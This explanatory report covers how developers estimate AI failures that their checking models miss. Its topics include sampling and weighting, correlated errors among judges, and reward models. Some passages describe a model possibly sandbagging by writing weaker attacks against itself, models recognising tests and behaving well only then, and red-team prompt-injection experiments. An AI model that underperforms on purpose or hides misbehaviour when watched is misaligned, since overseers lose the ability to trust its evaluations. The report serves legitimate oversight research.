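A developer who knows the checking model's recall can estimate the total number of failures, including those it didn't flag. In the example, its recall is 60% and the reviewers recognise 90% of the failures they read, so the estimate is 54 confirmed failures divided by 0.6 × 0.9, or 100. But a developer can measure recall only on outputs whose failures are already known, and these may not resemble real use. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that picks out harmful text in logged conversations. When the developers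 allowed it to flag at most 5% of safe items in their own test set, it caught 93.2% of harmful responses but only 78.6% of harmful requests. If it flagged 93 real failures, the first recall figure would imply about 7 unflagged ones and the second about 25. A new kind of failure that the classifier rarely caught could add any number of unflagged failures to either estimate.

### Weighting each result by its chance of review

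A developer can review suspicious outputs more often than others and still estimate how many outputs are failures overall, as long as it sets and records each output's chance of review. It then counts each confirmed failure as one divided by that chance, a method statisticians call *inverse-probability weighting*.

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 100 look suspicious and 900 look ordinary. The developer gives each suspicious output a 1 in 2 chance of review and each ordinary one a 1 in 30 chance, so reviewers read about 50 suspicious outputs and 30 ordinary ones. They find five failures in the first group and one in the second. The raw failure rate is 6 / 80, or 7.5%, but the weighted estimate is

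5 × 2 + 1 × 30 = 40 failures,

or 4% of the 1,000 outputs.

This works because a failure that reviewers have probability π of reading adds 1/π to the estimate if they read it and nothing if they don't, so its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1. Adding up these averages gives the true number of failures. The method can't account for failures in outputs that have no chance of review, because reviewers never find them and so there is nothing to weight.

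An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single sample. The one ordinary failure accounts for 30 of the 40 estimated failures. If the random selection had picked a sound output instead, the estimate would have been 10 failures, or 1%, instead of 40.

The problem is much worse in the main example, where reviewers read every flagged output but only a random 100 of the 99,100 unflagged ones. Each flagged failure therefore counts once in the estimate, while each failure found in the random sample counts 991 times. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, the estimated total is 60 when the sample contains no failures, which happens about 96% of the time, and 1,051 when it contains one, which covers nearly all the remaining cases. Across all possible samples the estimates average 100, the true total, but no single sample gives an estimate close to it.

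Weighting also can't correct for a selection process with unknown probabilities. Sheahan uses models to find failures from the way users respond in real conversations. The user whose spreadsheet lost its rows had an obvious reason to complain, while a user who received a plausible but false answer may never have noticed. Nobody knows what share of such failures produce a complaint. The failures found this way are real and useful, but there is no sound way to estimate a failure rate from their number.

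### Learning where to look from weaker versions

Weighted estimates become more precise when the developer can predict which cases are likely to fail. Learning to predict rare failures normally requires many examples of them, which the developer lacks. Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier versions of the program being tested, which failed much more often. They ran one experiment with a simulated car, where a failure was any collision with a wall, and another with a simulated body, where a failure was a fall.

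A second program learned from training records to estimate f, the chance of failure from a given starting point. To search for failures, the researchers drew many random starting points and tested the one with the highest f. To estimate the failure rate, they made the chance of testing a starting point proportional to the square root of f, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A starting point with a 1% chance of failure was a tenth as likely to be tested as one certain to fail. The square root gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate if the predictions of f are correct.

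| Number of attempts needed | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians for five programs. The last two show the number of attempts needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true rate. For the standing task, the predictor reduced the attempts needed to find a failure about 3,100-fold, but reduced those needed to estimate the failure rate only 34-fold. One weak spot is enough to find a failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

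The method relies on the final program failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed. If training has introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a low f, so the tests will seldom include it. Most estimates will then be too low, but occasionally a test will include the new failure, and its huge weight will make the estimate far too high. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker programs usually overestimates the chance of failure, which is the safer error. Their simulations recorded every fall and collision automatically, whereas tests of a language model usually depend on a judge that makes mistakes.

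In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models, which can answer the same request differently each time. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, a judge rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test that samples one answer per request would therefore miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

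To avoid taking 10,000 samples, the researchers altered each model's internal calculations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from this less safe version and weighted each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives it once in ten. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.001. If the answer appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which is the original model's actual rate. In the experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

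The altered model must be able to give every harmful answer the original can give. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's own probabilities, but some failures may still be too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose the original model's usual mistake is to delete whole rows, while the altered model nearly always deletes the entire sheet. A sample from the altered model will contain many deleted sheets, which carry almost no weight in the estimate, and few or none of the deleted rows that make up most of the risk. The estimate will usually be much too low.

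Another way to use a less safe model is to blend its predictions with the original's in several proportions, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original. If three blends, each an equal step closer to the original, fail at rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the next step should give 0.01%. This avoids extreme weights but assumes the rate keeps falling by the same factor where nobody has measured it. The estimate would also be wrong if the two models tended to fail in different ways.

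Both approaches estimate the risk for particular requests. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may be badly wrong for another that means the same thing.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Because queries vary in risk, Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set than the one they test. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if it didn't do so on the first attempt. They take the ten queries with the highest p, fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to the size of the larger set.

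Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent for the riskiest of 10,000 queries will be about 2.7, a chance of one in 460. For the riskiest of 100,000 it will be about 1.8, or one in 60. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore give warning of a serious problem even if every answer was acceptable.

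The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous information, using 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%, and about a third of forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but simply counting failures would give no estimate if the test found none.

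In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation to measure than the probability of any harmful answer. Ten queries are also few enough for chance to affect the fitted line. The most important assumption is that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may use it in new ways.

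Sheahan and Carroll's results show how much such a change can matter. They used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict failure rates for much newer models, and 95% of their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. But for the kinds of failure most closely linked to tools and multi-step tasks, which those conversations rarely involved, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds.

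A developer that already has real conversations can choose which to examine. OpenAI has a method for this called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which aims to make safety evaluation more efficient. It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. A logistic classifier is a simple model that turns a list of numbers into a probability, and it can score a conversation with far less computation than a reasoning model needs to read it. The selection works only if failures look different from sound answers in the numbers the classifier receives. A macro that deletes whole rows may have almost the same numbers as one that clears the right cells. As with flags, the failures in the selected conversations can't be used to estimate an overall rate unless every conversation had a known chance of selection.

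### How much of the budget to spend on random checks

Checking randomly chosen outputs leaves reviewers less time to read flagged ones. The table shows what different splits of the 1,000 reviews between flagged and random outputs would achieve, assuming reviewers read the 900 flags in no particular order and find no failures in the random sample.

| Random checks | Flags read | Failures confirmed among flags | Upper bound for unflagged outputs | Unflagged failures the bound allows |
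|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 54 | 3.0% | 2,925 |
| 300 | 700 | 42 | 1.0% | 985 |
| 500 | 500 | 30 | 0.6% | 592 |
| 900 | 100 | 6 | 0.3% | 329 |

Going from 100 random checks to 500 means confirming 24 fewer failures, and the upper bound on unflagged failures is still 592 when there are only 40. A review budget of this size is too small to reassure a developer about rare failures. Break-even precision isn't enough to decide how to split the budget between flagged cases and random checks, because a random check contributes to the estimate even when it finds nothing.

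The first hundred or so random checks are still worth doing. If reviewers read flags in order of risk, they only have to skip the lowest-risk flags to make time for these checks. In the earlier queue of 500 flags, the last 100 contained one real failure. Random checks can reveal a common kind of failure that the checking model misses. If 5% of unflagged outputs shared a fault that the model never flags, 100 random checks would include at least one example 99.4% of the time.

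Results from random checks can also be combined over time. A team that reads 100 unflagged outputs a week and finds no failures for 30 weeks has 3,000 clean results, which lower the bound to 0.1%. This holds only if the primary model, the checking model and the way people use them stay much the same. After a major update, the count should start again.

When the main purpose is to estimate a failure rate, Uesato and colleagues suggest running equal numbers of random and aimed tests side by side. The developer uses the random estimate if it includes at least several failures, and otherwise uses the aimed one. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone. The random tests are a valuable safeguard when failures are fairly common, but in the example, 500 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding no more than one failure, so the developer would nearly always use the aimed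 estimate.

The right split also depends on how much harm an unread failure can do. If the worst outcome is a needless question at the end of a message, a bound of 3% may be good enough. If one failure could destroy a customer's database, no practical number of random checks will be enough. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that can't accept more than one crash in 100 million miles, and would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident of meeting the limit. In such cases it makes more sense to put most of the review budget into aimed searches and to limit the damage in advance, for example by saving a copy of every spreadsheet before a macro runs. Some random checks are still worth keeping, because they are the only reviews that could find a fault no checking model raises.

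## Failures that the checking model shares with the model it checks

Some failures never reach a reviewer because the checking model happened to miss them, and it might flag them on a second try. Others go unflagged because the checking model makes the same mistake as the primary model. For example, if both models have learned that a spreadsheet command clears cells when it actually deletes rows, the primary model will write a faulty macro and the checking model will approve it.

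A *shared blind spot* is a failure that the primary model makes and the checking model does not flag. All 40 unflagged failures in the last section's example were therefore shared blind spots, whatever their cause. The cause still affects the remedy, because running the same checking model again may catch failures it missed by chance but won't catch those it missed by making the same mistake as the primary model.

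### What overlap costs

Suppose two checking models each miss 20% of the primary model's failures. If their misses are unrelated, the second model misses 20% of what the first let through, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures get past both. If they miss exactly the same failures, 20% get past both and the second model adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If the two miss rates are a and b, the share that both miss is

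ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for two equally accurate models, 1 if they are identical.

| Each model misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The correlation of 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from different families, and 0.36 is their average for pairs from the same family. In the last row, two correlated models that each miss 10% do about as well together as two independent ones that each miss 20%, so higher accuracy can make up for overlap.

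The formula also applies to a primary model and a single checker. Suppose both answer the same true-or-false questions, each gets 20% wrong, and the checker flags an answer whenever it disagrees. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of the questions. The checker would therefore miss nearly half of the primary model's failures, even though it answers 80% of the questions correctly.

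### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a collection covering 71 models, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

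A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own will miss an error if it makes the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Some of the matching wrong answers may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both answer correctly will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong. Such mistakes would also make accurate models look more alike than they are.

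Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

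In the same study, nine judges graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

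A panel of judges suffers from the same overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the 51 may be ambiguous sentences that people and models read differently. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

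Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. If three checkers each miss 20 of 100 failures, and any two have exactly four misses in common, all three might miss the same four failures, or there might be no failure that all three miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore counts joint failures directly. All 67 models in one test got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, and all 18 in another failed the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems. On 79 science questions, there were no joint failures when the models chose from a list but 10 when they had to write their own answers. These counts are small, and models that are all wrong may still disagree, which would expose an error. Even so, studies that use only multiple-choice questions may understate how often models fail together in ordinary use.

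Most of these experiments had models answer or judge the same fixed questions. A critic may do better than these results suggest, because it can search a finished answer for faults. It may do worse if a plausible answer leads it into the same error. Gorbett and colleagues did not test one model judging another's writing, but they note that errors may be more correlated in that case.

### One model reviewing its own code

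OpenAI's code reviewer and its coding agent Codex use the same underlying model for different tasks, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer consistently caught a smaller share of the known issues in code written by Codex than in code written by people.

Shared blind spots would produce that result, but Codex's remaining errors may also be harder for any reviewer to find. Running a reviewer from another developer on the same code would help to distinguish these explanations. If that reviewer's recall fell by as much, the errors are probably harder to find. Otherwise, blind spots shared by Codex and its reviewer would be the better explanation.

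The test can't measure shared blind spots, however, because the known issues all came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier generation of OpenAI's reviewer. A fault that both generations miss isn't on the list, so it doesn't lower the measured recall.

The other measure was the share of comments that led the author to change the code, which was 46% for Codex's code and 53% for people's. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight hasn't meaningfully weakened, though they acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists. The rate doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer misses. If Codex's code contained 100 serious faults, a reviewer that commented on 80 of them and one that commented on 10 could both have a rate of 46%.

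### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A checking model's score can also reflect a flaw that its critique doesn't mention, which leaves the reviewer nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap with the model they had trained both to score whether an answer contains a flaw and to write critiques. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between them once using its scores and once using its critiques. With the critiques, they rejected the answer with the more severe valid fault, as rated by people. If the scores pick better answers, the model is using information about quality that it doesn't state in its critiques.

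The score did better than critiques on summaries and on the logic puzzle with true-or-false variables, but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions. One possible reason is that people checked each critique, or an exact rule did for the artificial tasks, while nobody checked the score. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew.

Some of the gap may be harmless. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model could recognise the style of a worker who often made mistakes and mark the summary down without finding a particular fault. But if a model scores a macro as probably flawed and then makes only a trivial complaint about variable names, a reviewer will reject the complaint and may approve the macro. Developers could reduce this risk by sending answers with a high flaw score to people even when the critique is weak. These flags would take longer to check because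 the reviewer would have to search the whole answer. The models in the experiment date from 2022 and learned only by imitation, so the size of the gap in current critics is uncertain.

### A model that attacks itself

Red teaming has a similar split between diagnosing a weakness and exploiting it. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls et al., 2026) tested AI agents in simulated workplaces with harmful user requests and prompt injections. After each failed attack, one session diagnosed the failure and one wrote the next attempt. The same model filled every role, so the set-ups differed only in which session did which task. Success depended on the final state of the simulated workplace, such as a changed account, not on a judge's opinion.

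| Diagnosis by | Next attack by | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A separate session | A separate session | 57.3% |
| The session under attack | A separate session | 63.2% |
| The session under attack | The session under attack | 46.2% |

The session under attack gave the more useful diagnoses, partly because it still had its own reasoning. When the researchers removed that reasoning, success fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. But the same session was much worse at turning its diagnosis into a new attack. Refusals rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%, which explains part of the drop. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.1 in one agent framework refused only 3.6% of the time and its success with harmful requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with *sandbagging*, or performing below one's ability, but they don't claim to have shown intent.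 The session may also have written worse attacks simply because it was full of material from another task.

A developer who lets a model test itself can therefore overestimate the model's robustness. In this experiment, such a developer would have recorded an attack success rate of 46%, although the same model could reach 63% when a separate session wrote the attacks. Starting a fresh session takes almost no extra effort and corrects most of that error. It can't correct a gap in what the model has learned, because the fresh session has the same gap.

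### When the reward model fails too

Shared blind spots do more harm during training. If the primary model writes a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, training will reinforce the failure.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searched for such cases with a red-team model that wrote each harmful request together with one harmful and one safe reply. The system sent the request to the primary model and separately had the reward model score the two prepared replies. This can reveal a fault in the reward model alone, in the primary model alone or in both. In the first round, 63.5% of tests exposed a fault in at least one of the two models, but this figure doesn't separate joint failures from the rest.

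The researchers then repaired the reward model and used it to retrain the primary model. An unrepaired reward model would have gone on rewarding the same harmful answers. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, 95% of the primary model's answers were safe after the full repair, compared with 86% when the researchers retrained the primary model on 3,000 of their test cases without repairing the reward model. The full repair used more cases, but it reached 91% with only 2,000, so repairing the reward model probably accounts for much of the difference.

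A second round of tests exposed weaknesses only 4.3% of the time. As with GPT-Red, this low rate mainly shows that the model resists the attacker that supplied its training examples. Both models were small, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The search depended on another judge, which could have its own blind spots. Three researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. Even if all 100 labels had been "safe", the judge could still be wrong about up to 3% of the answers it passes, by the rule of three.

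### Models that notice a test

Even a perfectly accurate checking model can find nothing if the primary model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Suppose the primary model would misbehave in 10% of certain situations in real use, but recognises half of the tests that imitate them and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The tests will show a failure rate of 5%. Adding more checking models won't change this, because the missing failures never appear in a transcript.

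Petri uses an auditor model to invent scenarios from short human instructions. In version 2.0, Anthropic tried to make these scenarios harder to recognise as tests. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's moves before the primary model sees it and triggers a rewrite if something looks implausible. People also revised the instructions by hand, adding specific names, places and background so the auditor had less to invent, and removing wording that hinted nobody was watching.

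Some clues are unavoidable. For example, a scenario about misusing sensitive information has to give the model sensitive information, even if that looks suspicious. The revisions therefore focused on avoidable clues, such as users who behave strangely and tools that return inconsistent results.

On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new instructions alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. With both, a model that had mentioned the test in 20% of transcripts would mention it in about 10.5%. These figures cover only cases where the model's reasoning stated that it was in a test. A model may recognise a test without writing that it does, and Anthropic has no concrete evidence of how much the changes affect that.

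Most of the models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. Recognising the test may have made little difference to their behaviour, or they may have still recognised it but no longer mentioned it. Comparing these results with the same models' behaviour in real use would be more informative than either rate alone.

### Using checkers that differ from the primary model

Using a checking model from another developer made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues. Fifteen open models from five families judged whether fixed claims were true, and simple classifiers extracted each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second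 type of classifier, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the models come from different families.

Kohli found the same weak effect. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. His panel was never clearly better than its best single member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, reports more encouraging results. Its correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the panel beat every individual judge even though its 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. A developer should therefore measure the correlation on its own tasks before paying for a second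 checker.

Researchers can measure part of that overlap without an answer key by checking whether the models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they must have made the same error. On most of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

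Giving the checker different information has stronger support. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that could see the relevant source document with judges that could not. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Judges without the document scored at most 0.587, while those with it scored at least 0.775. Tools can also help by giving the checker new information. A checker that shares the primary model's misunderstanding of a spreadsheet command will still see rows disappear if it runs the macro on a copy, but it won't learn from this that the user needed those rows.

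The case for having people start scenarios is more indirect. A person can start from an incident or a worry that neither model would have produced, and the hand-revised instructions in Petri 2.0 made tests harder to recognise. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters on tasks where nine models are equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. However, people set the correct answers in that study, which may favour the human voters, and labelling sentences is very different from inventing scenarios. A direct test would have people and models write the same number of scenarios, then count the failures that only one group's scenarios exposed.

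### Whether stronger checkers will close the gap

There is good evidence for part of the common claim that these problems will shrink as checking models improve. In the earlier test on past bugs, an agent using Claude Opus 5 found far more bugs than a similar agent using a model about five months older. Gorbett and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were good at exposing the errors that less accurate ones shared. Given one true and one false claim that two weaker classifiers had both accepted, the more accurate classifiers ranked the true claim higher about 90% of the time. These classifiers had trained on similar claims, however, and methods for finding shared errors did much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

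Using a stronger judge doesn't make up for missing information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges without the source document scored 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587, from the lowest tier of model to the highest. A stronger judge also doesn't necessarily make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another, cheaper kind of judge, and that they remained correlated when each vendor's higher-tier model was used. Trębacz and colleagues expect OpenAI's coding agent to improve in parallel with its reviewer, which would leave the reviewer with fewer but harder faults to find.

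Both sides could be right in the true-or-false example. Suppose the primary model and the checker each improve from 20% wrong answers to 10%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. The share of questions that both get wrong falls from 9.8% to 6.4%, so fewer failures go unflagged. But unflagged failures now make up 64% of the primary model's failures, up from 49%. Flagged failures fall by almost two thirds, from about 10 per 100 questions to fewer than 4, while the real failure rate only halves. A developer who counted only confirmed failures would conclude that the primary model had improved more than it had.
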